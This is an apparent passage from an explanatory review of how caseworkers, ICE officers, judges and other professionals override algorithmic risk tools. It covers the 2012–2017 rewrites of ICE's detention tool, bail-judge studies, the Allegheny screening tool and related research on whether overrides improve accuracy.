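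Lu's two conditions could help explain why judges disagree about using a risk score. A judge who sees bail as a forecasting problem may welcome the score, while one who thinks every defendant deserves individual attention may resist it even after seeing proof of its accuracy. This is an extrapolation, because liking AI in general is different from accepting its advice about a particular defendant. Rejecting the score in favor of individual attention is not necessarily an error if the judge thinks fairness requires a personal hearing, but it is an error if the judge wrongly believes that a personal impression predicts better.

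### A limited supply of overrides

Even a caseworker who has clear aims and trusts the tool the right amount might treat similar families differently. Pokharel and colleagues start from the fact that caseworkers cannot override a rule as often as they like, because housing places run out, managers ask questions, and each exception takes time. If overriding the rule now makes it harder to override later, the decision about one family depends partly on which families might come next.

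In one model, two households arrive in each period and the caseworker has one housing place. The rule gives it to the needier household. The caseworker can override the rule and give it to the other household, but this helps only if that household would benefit more. If need and benefit are unrelated, the chance of that is 50%.

The smallest case with a real choice has two periods and one override. Suppose that when an override would help, the average gain is 10 points of welfare. In the second period the caseworker should use a remaining override for any gain at all, because it will then expire. Before knowing who will arrive, the caseworker can work out what a saved override is worth:

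value of saving it = chance that an override would help × average gain when it does = 0.5 × 10 = 5

The caseworker should therefore override in the first period only for a gain of at least 5. If the gain is 4, the caseworker should follow the rule and wait. If the same two households arrived in the second period, the caseworker should override for them, so the two decisions differ even though neither is a mistake.

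The average gain from overrides does not determine how often a caseworker should override. In the next invented example, overrides bring the same average gain at two agencies, but at the second agency, most of that gain comes from rare emergencies.

| | Agency with steady gains | Agency with rare emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Gain when an override helps | Always 10 | 2 nine times in ten, 82 once in ten |
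| Average gain | 10 | 10 |
| Smallest gain worth an override in the first period | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of an override in the first period | 50% | 5% |
| Chance of an override in the second period | 25% | 48% |

Staff at the second agency were sensibly waiting for an emergency, but an auditor who looked only at the first period might conclude that they were timid or too trusting of the rule. If every gain were a hundred times larger, the threshold would be too, and the chances in the table would stay the same. Pokharel and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of periods and overrides, as long as the distribution of benefits keeps its shape.

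The model describes what an ideal caseworker would do. To see whether real caseworkers behave similarly, Pokharel and colleagues studied homelessness records from St. Louis for 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there placed households either in emergency shelters or in transitional housing, which is scarcer and offers more support. The caseworkers had no scoring formula or recommendations, so the researchers inferred a baseline rule from past placements by fitting a decision tree, a short flow chart of questions, to 34 facts about each household. They counted a placement as an override when it differed from the tree's prediction, so an "override" here is a departure from the caseworkers' own usual practice. Some overrides may be cases the tree got wrong, although the main results were similar with simpler and more complex trees.

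Caseworkers' decisions varied with the space available. After a week in which 4.4 more households than usual left transitional housing (a typical fluctuation), caseworkers had 19 per cent lower odds of sending a household to a shelter when the inferred rule pointed to transitional housing. The odds of an override in the other direction were about 10 per cent higher, but that result is statistically weaker. Both results fit the model, in which a free place makes an override easier. As Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge, the results also fit the simpler idea that people use whatever space they have.

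The odds of an override were also 24 per cent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and 41 per cent lower in December than in October, when the federal budget year begins. The model predicts that overrides will be used early when the gains from them are steady, because waiting is unlikely to turn up a much better case.

Staffing could also explain the weekly pattern of overrides. Fewer people work at weekends, so caseworkers may follow the usual pattern then and leave difficult decisions until Monday. Having more cases on Monday would not by itself raise the share of placements that are overrides, but families who have waited all weekend may be in worse shape than those who arrive on a Wednesday, and caseworkers may disagree with the usual placement more often in such cases. The St. Louis data cannot distinguish this explanation from careful budgeting. Under either explanation, two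 similar families could receive different placements because they arrived on different days, even if no caseworker misjudged their needs.

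## What happens when a tool is rewritten to suit its users?

When staff keep overriding a tool, their agency can retrain them or change the tool. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) changed the tool. In 2012 it introduced the Risk Classification Assessment to help officers decide whom to detain during their deportation cases. By early 2013 ICE required an assessment for nearly every adult in its custody. The tool had gone through 19 versions by late 2016, though many barely differed.

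Immigration detention is civil, so it is meant to stop people from absconding or harming others, not to punish them. The Obama administration hoped that a risk score would limit detention to people who posed one of those risks and make decisions more uniform across the country. Evans and Koulish (2020) reconstructed the score's formula in *Manipulating Risk*, using more than 1,700 pages of documents they obtained by suing the government. They also asked for the evidence behind the choice of factors and points but received none.

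### From interview to decision

The officer first looks for "special vulnerabilities", such as pregnancy or serious illness. The software then checks whether the law requires detention, as it does after some criminal convictions. Next, it calculates a public safety score, based mostly on criminal records, and a flight risk score, based mostly on an interview. In the first version, the flight risk score rose if the person had no stable address and fell if they had family nearby.

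The software converts each score into a low, medium or high risk level and combines the two levels into one of four outputs. It can recommend release under supervision, detention with the option of release on bond, or detention without bond. The fourth output, "supervisor to determine", leaves the decision open.

The officer records whether they agree and can add comments. A supervisor then makes the final decision and has to type a justification if that decision differs from the recommendation. When the output is "supervisor to determine", the supervisor has no recommendation to override and so doesn't have to justify the decision.

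Evans and Koulish report how the outputs compared with supervisors' decisions in early 2013.

| | Tool's output | Supervisors' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Detention without bond | 47% | 76% |
| Detention with bond | 33% | 15% |
| Release | 0.8% | 10% |
| Supervisor to determine | 20% | – |

Supervisors overrode 25 per cent of the tool's recommendations and were much harsher than the tool overall. But they also released far more people than it recommended, and a large share of those releases probably came from the fifth of cases that the tool left for them to decide.

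The most common reason for an override was a software fault. The tool recommended bond for people in a fast-track deportation process, although the law requires ICE to detain them. Supervisors corrected these recommendations case by case, and ICE fixed the tool within months.

The next most common reason was driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs. Supervisors changed the recommendation from bond to detention without bond in about 30 per cent of these cases. Some field offices automatically detained all such people, while others set a standard bond of $25,000. These overrides exposed a disagreement over policy, but headquarters had already told staff that the tool did not replace local rules on bond.

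### One driver, three versions

In January 2014 ICE changed the points and the thresholds. It told field offices in a memo that it wanted the tool to match the decisions staff were making, and that it expected fewer overrides as a result. According to Evans and Koulish, the changes reflected supervisors' habit of detaining people with criminal records. ICE had no evidence that people with low scores had gone on to commit crimes after release.

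ICE rewrote the tool again in February 2015 to match President Obama's new enforcement priorities, which included recent arrivals. Anyone who had crossed the border illegally since the start of 2014 now received 14 flight risk points, and 9 were enough for a "high" rating. The tool no longer counted a history of absconding.

Mateo is an invented man who crossed the border illegally in 2010. He has a lawyer and has lived with his American wife at the same address for more than a year. Police charge him with driving without a licence a year after he was convicted of the same offence, and ICE then takes him into custody. In the last column, only his date of arrival differs.

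| | 2012 version | 2014 version | 2015 version | 2015 version, if he had arrived in March 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety points | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Public safety risk | Low | Medium | Low | Low |
| Flight risk points | −5 | −10 | −3 | 11 |
| Flight risk | Low | Low | Low | High |
| Output | Release | Supervisor to determine | Release | Supervisor to determine |

Mateo became a medium risk to the public in 2014 because ICE lowered the threshold from 5 points to 4. In 2013, a supervisor who always detained people with two driving offences would have had to override the tool and explain why in order to detain him. A year later, the supervisor could have detained him without doing either.

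Some of the edits made the tool more lenient. In 2014 ICE reduced the points for petty theft and began recommending release for people with a low public safety risk and a medium flight risk. In 2015 it stopped counting minor traffic offences, which is why the tool again recommended release for Mateo. But the 2015 version also stopped recommending bond for anyone.

Bond then almost vanished in New York. According to the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2020), the city's field office offered bond in 559 of 3,920 decisions in 2014, 45 of 1,926 in 2015 and 1 of 1,524 in 2016. The number of cases halved after the new priorities came in, so the office may have had a different mix of people. Even so, such a steep fall in the year the tool stopped recommending bond suggests that staff were following its recommendations.

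### Disagreement under an unchanged formula

Koulish and Calvo analysed 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016 in *The Human Factor* (2019). They count any objection to the tool's output as "dissent", including an officer's objection that the supervisor then rejects. They focused on two versions of the tool, each used for many months, because changes in dissent within those periods could not be due to changes in the formula.

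| Share of cases in which officers dissented | Version 2.3 (from around the 2012 election) | Version 6.3 (2015–2016) |
|---|---|---|
| People rated a low security risk | 32.6% | 20.3% |
| People rated a high security risk | 17.8% | 1.7% |

Officers dissented less under the later version, but they were now about twelve times as likely to dispute a low rating as a high one. Koulish and Calvo split the gap into a part explained by measured differences between the two groups of cases, such as flight risk and the office's caseload, and an unexplained part. The unexplained part, which they call "punitive bias", grew from 4.7 of 14.9 percentage points to 9.9 of 18.6.

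Some of it may have other causes. The researchers' model may have left out something worrying that an officer read in a file. Officers also have little to dispute when the law requires detention, which would reduce dissent on high-risk cases.

The timing of dissent is harder to justify on the merits of the cases. Under Version 6.3, officers dissented more on Thursdays and less on Fridays, which looks like occasion noise across a whole workforce. In the year after the 2012 election, officer dissent fell from 30 per cent to just over 15, perhaps because staff were getting used to a new tool. Familiarity can't explain the rise from about 4 per cent to almost 14 as the 2016 election approached. The mix of cases was also changing, but after Koulish and Calvo allowed for the changes they could measure, the unexplained gap between dissent in low-risk and high-risk cases still grew as each election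 approached.

Caseload had a less consistent effect. When an office had more cases, the unexplained gap narrowed under Version 2.3 but widened under Version 6.3. Workload seems to have mattered, but the results don't show that busy officers are consistently harsher.

On 26 September 2016 the officers' union endorsed Donald Trump for president. In the six weeks around that date, officers disputed 26 per cent of low ratings on average, but 43.5 per cent the day after the endorsement and 53.1 per cent the day after that. The size of the jump is uncertain, because Koulish and Calvo's statistical model estimates average dissent on low ratings in the same weeks at only 7 per cent. In the model, the gap still widened by about 4.6 percentage points after the endorsement.

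### The release recommendation disappears

*Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* (2020) reports that officers began dissenting from the tool's recommendations in February 2017, soon after President Trump took office, and argues that their dissent led to the next rewrite. On 5 June 2017 ICE removed "release" from the tool's possible outputs. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, said the change was meant to fit Trump's executive order on immigration enforcement, according to Government Executive's *Border Agents Hacked Their 'Risk Assessment' System To Recommend Detention* (2018). ICE also cut by two-thirds the share of cases that the tool referred to a supervisor, so the tool now recommended detention in more than nine in ten cases.

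The change was so sudden that Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, could compare decisions just before and just after it. Releases, including releases on bond, fell from around 10 per cent of decisions to around 5 per cent. The tool now recommended detention for many people whose cases it would previously have left open, but officers overrode recommendations to detain only slightly more often than before. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against the tool's recommendation.

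According to the ABA Journal, an ICE spokesman said that deportation officers always make the final decision. Formally they did, but they released half as many people after the software changed.

Hausman reports that before June 2017, ICE officers overrode well over half of the tool's recommendations to release and almost none of its recommendations to detain. By contrast, the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study usually overrode recommendations to detain. Hausman suggests that ICE officers may be more compliant because they answer to supervisors, while judges are independent.

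ICE changed several parts of the tool on the same day, so Hausman could not measure the effect of each change separately. The cut in referrals may have mattered more than the removal of the release recommendation, which officers had mostly rejected.

### Two ways to reach zero overrides

Suppose an agency assesses 100 people with the same scores, and its staff would detain 60 of them if left to themselves.

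| Tool's output for all 100 people | People detained | Overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Release, which staff often reject | 60 | 60 |
| Supervisor to determine | 60 | 0 |
| Detention, which staff often reject | 60 | 40 |
| Detention, which staff always follow | 100 | 0 |

If the agency replaces "release" with "supervisor to determine", all 60 overrides disappear, but no decision changes. The agency has changed the tool to match its users' decisions, much as ICE did in 2014. If the agency instead recommends detention and staff always comply, there are again no overrides, but 40 more people are detained because staff have changed their decisions to match the tool, as many did in 2017.

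A low override rate is therefore not evidence of accuracy or consistency. Accuracy depends on what the 100 people would have done after release. And if the output is "supervisor to determine", one office could detain 20 people and another 90 without either recording an override.

The dissent rate can also fall because the tool rates fewer people as low risk, as happened at ICE between 2012 and 2016. If officers dissented from each rating as often as they did under Version 6.3, they would dissent in 11 per cent of cases when half the people were rated low risk and half high risk. If only one person in ten were rated low risk and the rest high risk, they would dissent in less than 4 per cent, without any officer becoming more willing to accept the tool's advice.

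### The 2024 audit

In June 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General published an audit of the tool. ICE released 11,754 (3 per cent) of the 339,478 people whom the tool recommended detaining in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, according to HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG*.

But officers skipped the assessment for 79,977 of 244,376 detained people in fiscal year 2023, about a third, and for 43 per cent the year before. The Newark and New York offices completed every required assessment, while Houston completed 31 per cent, Seattle 29 and Denver 25. Of the 25 field offices, ten completed at least 90 per cent and nine completed less than 75.

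Officers in San Antonio believed that everyone in custody needed an assessment, but officers in Houston said each office could "do things their way". As with the Los Angeles police, headquarters was not checking. The office that oversaw the tool closed in January 2017, and ICE gave no one else the job. An override rate covers only people with a score, so Denver could have had a very low rate while not using the tool for three in four people.

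The 3 per cent figure is even less informative than it looks, because the tool seems to have recommended detention for nearly everybody. By subtraction, ICE assessed about 338,000 detained people over the two years, almost the same as the number it recorded as recommended for detention, though the two counts cannot cover exactly the same records. When a tool gives everyone the same recommendation, even 97 per cent agreement is no better than chance, so kappa is zero.

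The auditors also sampled 266 of the releases that went against the tool's advice and found that 190 lacked a sufficient justification. A poorly explained release may still have been the right decision. Only 328 of the 11,754 people released were rated a high risk to public safety, while 11,608 were rated a high flight risk. If ICE was still using its 2015 scoring, many of them could have received that rating simply because they arrived after 2013. The sample contained no decisions to detain, so it cannot show whether staff justified those any better.

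ICE accepted the auditors' two recommendations to put an office in charge of the tool and to write a formal policy on when to use it and how to justify departures from it.

### Less left to decide

Little is known publicly about how officers use the tool in 2026. The latest records available to researchers end in September 2023, according to Migrant Insider's *The Detention State*. ICE has since greatly narrowed the range of cases in which a score could lead to release.

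In September 2025 the Board of Immigration Appeals, whose rulings bind immigration judges, decided that judges cannot grant bond to anyone who entered the country without being admitted (summarised in a detainee's *Petition for Writ of Habeas Corpus*, 2025). At least six federal appeals courts have rejected detention without bond for such people when ICE arrests them inside the country, according to Law360's *2 More Circuits Reject No-Bond Rule For Interior ICE Arrests*. The Supreme Court may soon settle the question (Villagran, *ICE Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants*, 2026).

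The chance of release within two months of arrest fell from 16 per cent to 3 per cent during the first nine months of Trump's second term, according to the Deportation Data Project's *Report on First Nine Months of Immigration Enforcement Under Trump II*.

In New York the decline began earlier. In 2022 ICE settled a lawsuit by agreeing to decide each person's case individually. Lawyers for the detainees returned to court in March 2025, alleging that the New York office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025). Most of that period fell under President Biden. A year before it began, the same office had completed all of its risk assessments. A judge has since ordered ICE to comply with the settlement, as the detainees' lawyers announced in The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge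 Orders ICE to Follow the Law*.

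## Do overrides make decisions more accurate?

The auditors who examined ICE's tool could count the releases that went against its advice but could not determine how many were mistakes. Judging an override requires comparing what happened after it with what would have happened if the officer had followed the tool, and agency records usually contain only what happened.

### The outcomes nobody sees

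Harsh overrides are harder to check than lenient ones because of selective labels. When a judge jails someone the tool recommended releasing, no one can observe what that person would have done if released, so the records don't show which detentions were mistakes.

If judges act on information the tool does not have, jailed and released people with the same score are not comparable, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also argue. Suppose 20 defendants share a score, and a judge jails the five who threatened a witness. If three of the 15 released people offend, the obvious estimate of the jailed people's risk is also 20 per cent. But that estimate assumes the threats are irrelevant, so it cannot show whether the judge was right to act on them.

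The gap also affects the tools. If developers train a model only on families that staff chose to investigate, it estimates risk among families that already worried staff, not among all reported families. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the usual statistical corrections fail here because they require every case to have some chance of a recorded outcome.

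Disagreement between judges is unfair to defendants, but it helps researchers estimate how some jailed people would have behaved if released. One judge might release a person whom another would jail, and *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses these differences to train models. If a court assigns cases more or less at random, every judge gets a similar mix of people, so the records of lenient judges show how some of the people jailed by strict judges would have behaved. When the decision-maker knows things that are missing from the data, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can narrow the answer only to a range unless it makes further assumptions.

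In 2018, Kleinberg and colleagues used random assignment to compare bail judges with a machine-learning model. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the study's simulations suggested the model could have cut crime (mostly missed hearings) by up to 24.7 per cent, or jailing by up to 41.9 per cent. Strict judges jailed extra people from every level of risk, rather than just the riskiest of those whom lenient judges released.

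### One judge and a hundred defendants

That comparison doesn't show whether a judge who has seen an algorithm's advice improves on it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) tests this by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. The rates have to match because judges override for two reasons. Some want to release more or fewer people than the tool recommends, and some disagree with it about who is risky. Only the second kind of override tests whether the judge forecasts better than the algorithm.

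In an invented example, a judge sees 100 defendants and releases 70. Fourteen of the 70 offend or abscond. The algorithm would have released the 70 defendants with the lowest scores, most of whom the judge also released.

| | People | Offend or abscond if released |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and algorithm both release | 60 | 9 |
| Only the judge releases | 10 | 5 |
| Only the algorithm releases | 10 | 3 |
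| Neither releases | 20 | Not needed |

Of the 70 people the judge releases, 14 commit misconduct, or 20 per cent. The algorithm would also release 70 people, of whom 12 would commit misconduct, or about 17 per cent. The judge's overrides have therefore raised the misconduct rate by about 3 percentage points.

No court record contains the 3 in the third row, because the judge jailed those ten people. If a researcher ignored them and used only the 60 people whom both the judge and the algorithm would release, the algorithm's rate would be 9 ÷ 60, or 15 per cent. The judge would then seem 5 percentage points worse than the algorithm instead of 3.

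The researchers estimate the missing number from other judges' decisions about everyone in the court whose score is low enough for the algorithm to release them. For example, if judges who release 80 per cent of this group see 15 per cent of those they release offend or abscond, and judges who release 90 per cent see 16 per cent, then extending this trend to a hypothetical judge who releases the whole group gives 17 per cent, or 12 people in 70. The researchers repeat this for many different cut-offs to match each real judge with an algorithm that has the same release rate.

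### What 62 judges achieved

The 2023 working paper by Angelova and colleagues covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between October 2016 and March 2020. The tool, a points system, recommended detention for about 16 per cent of defendants. Judges overrode 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain and 12 per cent of the recommendations to release. The law allowed them to consider only the risk that a person would miss court or face a new arrest, so they could not properly pursue another aim, such as punishment.

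Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (about 15 per cent) higher under the judges than it would have been if the algorithm had made the decisions at the same release rates. An estimated 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent did worse than if they had chosen at random.

Releasing defendants at random would produce, on average, the same misconduct rate as releasing everyone, which the researchers estimated at 14.7 per cent. The actual rate among released defendants was 15.9 per cent. The judges jailed 17 per cent of defendants, yet the group they released was slightly riskier than if they had jailed nobody.

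The figure of nearly 70 per cent is less certain than the 90 per cent figure. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be as low as about 40 per cent. The main worry is the extended line, because no observed judge released everyone at every score. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient real judge and allowed for the best and worst cases beyond that, at least 87 per cent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Without using the assignment of judges, they could have concluded only that the share was between 0 and 98 per cent.

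Some judges might care more about violent crime than about missed hearings, and so score poorly on a measure that counts the two equally. But weighting each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society raised the figure only from 90 to 91 per cent.

The court gave its judges little chance to learn anything the tool had missed. They usually decided before the hearing, based on a written report. The hearing itself lasted less than five minutes, the judges rarely asked questions, and the prosecutor was almost never there. A judge like Ruben's, who reads a hospital letter and talks to a relative, has more private information to use but also more irrelevant impressions that could sway the decision. The results cannot be generalized to hearings like Ruben's.

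The better judges were hard to recognise. They had about as many years of experience as the others and overrode the tool about as often, though former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among them. Their success was more than luck, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second (a correlation of 0.64 after the researchers allowed for chance). But most judges had too few cases to tell with confidence which group they belonged to.

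### The judge against a model of the judge

A judge can do worse than an algorithm by following a poor rule or by applying a reasonable rule inconsistently. Half a century ago, psychologists found a way to separate the two, by building a formula that imitates an expert and comparing its accuracy with the expert's.

*Man versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) used judgements that Paul Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated how likely 861 psychiatric patients were to be psychotic rather than neurotic, based on the patients' scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted an equation that predicted their ratings from the 11 scales. He did not use the patients' diagnoses to fit it, so the equation reflected only how much weight that psychologist tended to give each scale.

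For 25 of the 29 psychologists, a model of the psychologist's judgments agreed with the patients' actual diagnoses better than the psychologist did. The average correlation with the diagnosis was 0.31 for the models and 0.28 for the psychologists. The gap is small but surprising, since each model was derived entirely from the judgments of the psychologist it outperformed. When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate than the psychologists in 72 per cent of comparisons.

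The explanation is that a formula applies the same weights every time. People get bored, tired and distracted, and give different ratings to identical profiles. Goldberg's equation separates what this costs from what the expert adds:

validity of the expert = validity of the model × consistency + extra insight

"Consistency" is the correlation between the expert's ratings and the model's, and "extra insight" is whatever the expert gets right that the model cannot reproduce. For the average psychologist the figures come to:

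0.31 × 0.77 + 0.046 ≈ 0.28

Departing from their own rule lowered the psychologists' accuracy by 0.07 (0.31 × 0.23), and their extra insight recovered 0.046 of that. They saw something in the profiles that a simple formula missed, but their inconsistency reduced their accuracy by more than this insight raised it.

Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists gave 0.35, better than the average psychologist or the average model. A model of that averaged rating did no better than the rating itself, as expected if models outperform psychologists by removing random error, because averaging has already removed most of it. A formula fitted to real diagnoses did better than any of these, at 0.44.

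Angelova and colleagues made the same comparison with bail judges. They trained a machine-learning model to predict judges' release decisions from the information the tool used, then ranked defendants by their predicted likelihood of release. Releasing defendants according to the rankings modeled on the better judges and on the worse ones gave nearly the same misconduct rates, both slightly higher than the algorithm's. So the two groups of judges used the recorded information in much the same way.

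The better and worse judges differed in the decisions that models of their behavior could not predict. The better judges made more accurate decisions than their own models did, so whatever led them to depart from habit was usually worth acting on. The worse judges were less accurate than their models, and the misconduct rate in their cases was 3.5 points above the algorithm's. Only 0.7 points of that gap came from how they usually weighed the recorded facts.

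Some of the rest is noise. After an unrelated defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, the worse judges' release rate was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. Other mistakes were systematic, so making the judges more consistent would not correct them. The worse judges were harder on people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, neither of which predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more willing to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct.

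Forecasting may explain only part of the better judges' advantage. They were about 13 points more likely than the others to order supervision before trial and 9 points more likely to impose conditions about drugs or alcohol. If supervision or treatment keeps people out of trouble, part of the lower misconduct comes from these orders rather than from the choice of whom to release. In the comparison with the algorithm, both count as skill.

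### When the screen showed the wrong score

Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had more information than the bail judges did. When someone phones the county's hotline to report possible neglect or abuse, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016 the worker has seen a score from 1 to 20, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool's estimate of how likely the children are to be the subject of another report or be placed in care. If the estimated chance of placement is high enough, the tool flags the case and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

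De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the risk scores that workers had seen and checked whether workers had followed the wrong ones. For more than a year, the software had sometimes retrieved a zero when it looked up a family's history, which made some scores incorrect. Most of the errors were small.

| What the screen showed | Share of families investigated |
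|---|---|
| A flag, whether right or wrong | 66% |
| A flag that should not have been there | 57% |
| A score of 11 to 15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| A score of 11 to 15 that was correct or too high | About 30% |

Workers did take the tool into account, investigating more of the families with high scores and fewer of those with low ones after its introduction. But when families had the same displayed score, workers were about twice as likely to investigate those whose score understated the risk. More than half of the investigated families with understated scores went on to receive services, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated families with similar displayed scores.

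The workers could do this because they could still see the history that the software had missed in the county's records. They had also heard the call and had learned the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired since then would do as well. Like the Dutch probation officers, the workers did not find the software fault, but they made up for it in individual cases.

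Workers only partly corrected the errors and still investigated most of the families with a false flag. A reanalysis by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, also found that when a flag was missing by mistake, the odds of an investigation fell by about a fifth.

The reanalysis also gives a reason to be cautious about the main result. Among families with the same correct score, those whose displayed score was too low had about 70 per cent higher odds of investigation than those whose displayed score was right. Workers who corrected the error perfectly would have treated the two groups alike. The error mostly affected families with particular kinds of history, who may have been more worrying in ways that neither score captured. If so, some of what looks like error correction was workers responding as they normally would to an alarming call.

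Allegheny's staff also narrowed the tool's racial gap. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by Cheng and colleagues, who estimated that the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 per cent between Black and white children in the rate of investigation. With workers making the decisions, the gap was 9 per cent. Fogliato and colleagues likewise found smaller disparities than the algorithm alone would have produced, but no real change from the years before the tool. The workers seem to have kept the tool from widening an existing gap. Neither result shows that the decisions were more accurate, because a smaller gap can come from better or worse judgements about individual children.

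A tool can also reduce racial disparity in people's decisions, the reverse of what happened in Allegheny, where people reduced the tool's disparity. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, giving workers access to a risk score reduced the excess of investigations among Black children whom the algorithm rated low risk. Workers may have used the score, rather than a stereotype, as their point of comparison.

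### When an override also changes the outcome

Predicting whether a defendant will abscond is mostly a forecasting task. In parole and student advising, the person who overrides the tool also gives or withholds help, which can change the outcome and make it harder to tell whether the override was more accurate than the tool.

Georgia uses a tool that scores people on parole from 1 to 10. The tool recommends standard supervision for scores up to 5, high supervision for 6 to 8, and specialised supervision for 9 and 10, but the parole officer can choose a different level. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, studied 8,352 people released between 2013 and 2015 whose scores were next to a cut-off.

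| Officer's decision | People | Arrested again within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the tool | 6,157 | 62% |
| Harsh override (more supervision) | 1,254 | 55% |
| Lenient override (less supervision) | 941 | 63% |

Assamidanov and Powell compared officers with different habits, treating the assignment of officers as random. They concluded that harsh overrides reduced reoffending, while lenient ones had no significant effect on it. They suggest that officers sometimes notice risks the algorithm misses.

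The evidence that the officers showed foresight is weak. If they had chosen 1,254 people at random for closer supervision, and close supervision works, fewer of those people would have been arrested and the overrides would look just as wise. Evidence of foresight would have to show that the people they chose benefited more from supervision than others with the same score would have. The officers' choices were not random. The people they chose had more convictions for violence and had served longer sentences, but they were also older and had fewer drug arrests, and some of those differences are associated with less reoffending regardless of what the officer does.

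If the finding is right, lenient overrides are useful in a different way. Officers spent less time on 941 people without a detectable rise in arrests, and could spend that time on others. However, a finding of "no significant difference" doesn't rule out a small increase in arrests.

Georgia State University gives its advisers an algorithm's predictions to help them decide which students to contact. According to Lee and colleagues, Schechtman and colleagues estimated in a randomised trial there that advisers had plausibly used information from outside the algorithm to choose about two-thirds of their interventions. The trial also found that an adviser's style affected how students did. So the advisers used their discretion heavily, probably drawing on real knowledge of students. But students' results depend on how well an adviser helps them as well as on which students the adviser picks,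 so an adviser with better results hasn't necessarily picked better.

### Hiring, medicine and admissions

The results for hiring resemble those for bail. Angelova and colleagues report that Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found that managers who overrode recommendations more often made worse hires overall. Managers' incentives may matter as much as their skill, since a manager who likes an applicant at interview can override the recommendation for reasons that have little to do with how the applicant will perform.

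The evidence from doctors is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite Abaluck and colleagues (2021), who studied treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and found that measurable differences in how patients respond did not justify most departures from the guidelines. Many doctors' choices were no better than random. But Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medicines less often than other patients do. Doctors have good reason to make the right decisions for themselves and their families, so perhaps they know when a guideline does not fit, though they may also just be overconfident.

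Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that showing radiologists an algorithm's predictions made their decisions more accurate on average only when they also had contextual information about the case. Without that information, a radiologist has little to add, because the algorithm has already analyzed the same image.

In the newest study, Lee and colleagues tested whether university admissions officers pay attention to a score at all. They built two models that were about equally accurate at predicting which applicants a selective American university would admit, but that put more than 70 per cent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications in the 2021–22 cycle, officers saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random. Showing officers the more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even where the models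 disagreed widely.

This is reassuring for applicants, because the choice between two equally good formulas is arbitrary and should not determine who is admitted. But officers who do not respond to an arbitrary difference may not respond to an informative one either. The experiment could not have been designed to show whether they admitted the right people, because admissions has no agreed right answer.

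### A trial of the Public Safety Assessment

Only one field trial has randomly varied whether judges see a risk assessment, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. The trial covered 1,891 cases and used the Public Safety Assessment. Judges who received the assessment followed its recommendations about 70 per cent of the time. Their rates of wrongly harsh and wrongly lenient decisions did not differ significantly from those of judges who decided without it, and this held for both sexes and across racial groups.

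The trial tested the effect of giving judges advice, which is related to but different from the effect of letting them reject it. To study the second effect, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) used the same trial to compare the decisions of judges who decided alone with the tool's recommendations. The recommendations had more errors overall and more false alarms, because the tool recommended cash bail too often.

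This seems to contradict Angelova and colleagues. Differences between the two places and tools may explain the conflict, but the studies also tested different things. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the tool's recommendations as they stood, including the cut-offs. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with an algorithm set to release the same share of defendants, so only the ranking of defendants mattered. A tool can rank people well and still recommend bail for far too many of them. Judges could therefore be better than a tool at choosing how many people to release but worse at choosing which ones. If so, a county would do better to move the cut-off than to ask its judges to correct the same mistake in every case.

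Virginia's sentencing tool did not detectably improve public safety, which fits the same pattern of small effects. Viljoen and colleagues (2019) pooled 22 observational studies and found that incarceration and reoffending both fell modestly after risk tools were introduced, but they rated more than half of the studies as at serious risk of bias.

### When an override is likely to help

The widest evidence on whether people and machines do better together comes from laboratory tasks. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when the person was more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Combinations showed losses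 on decision tasks but looked more promising on tasks that involved creating something. In Green and Chen's 2019 experiment on predicting reoffending, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, the algorithm's advice also made participants more accurate, but they remained less accurate than the algorithm.

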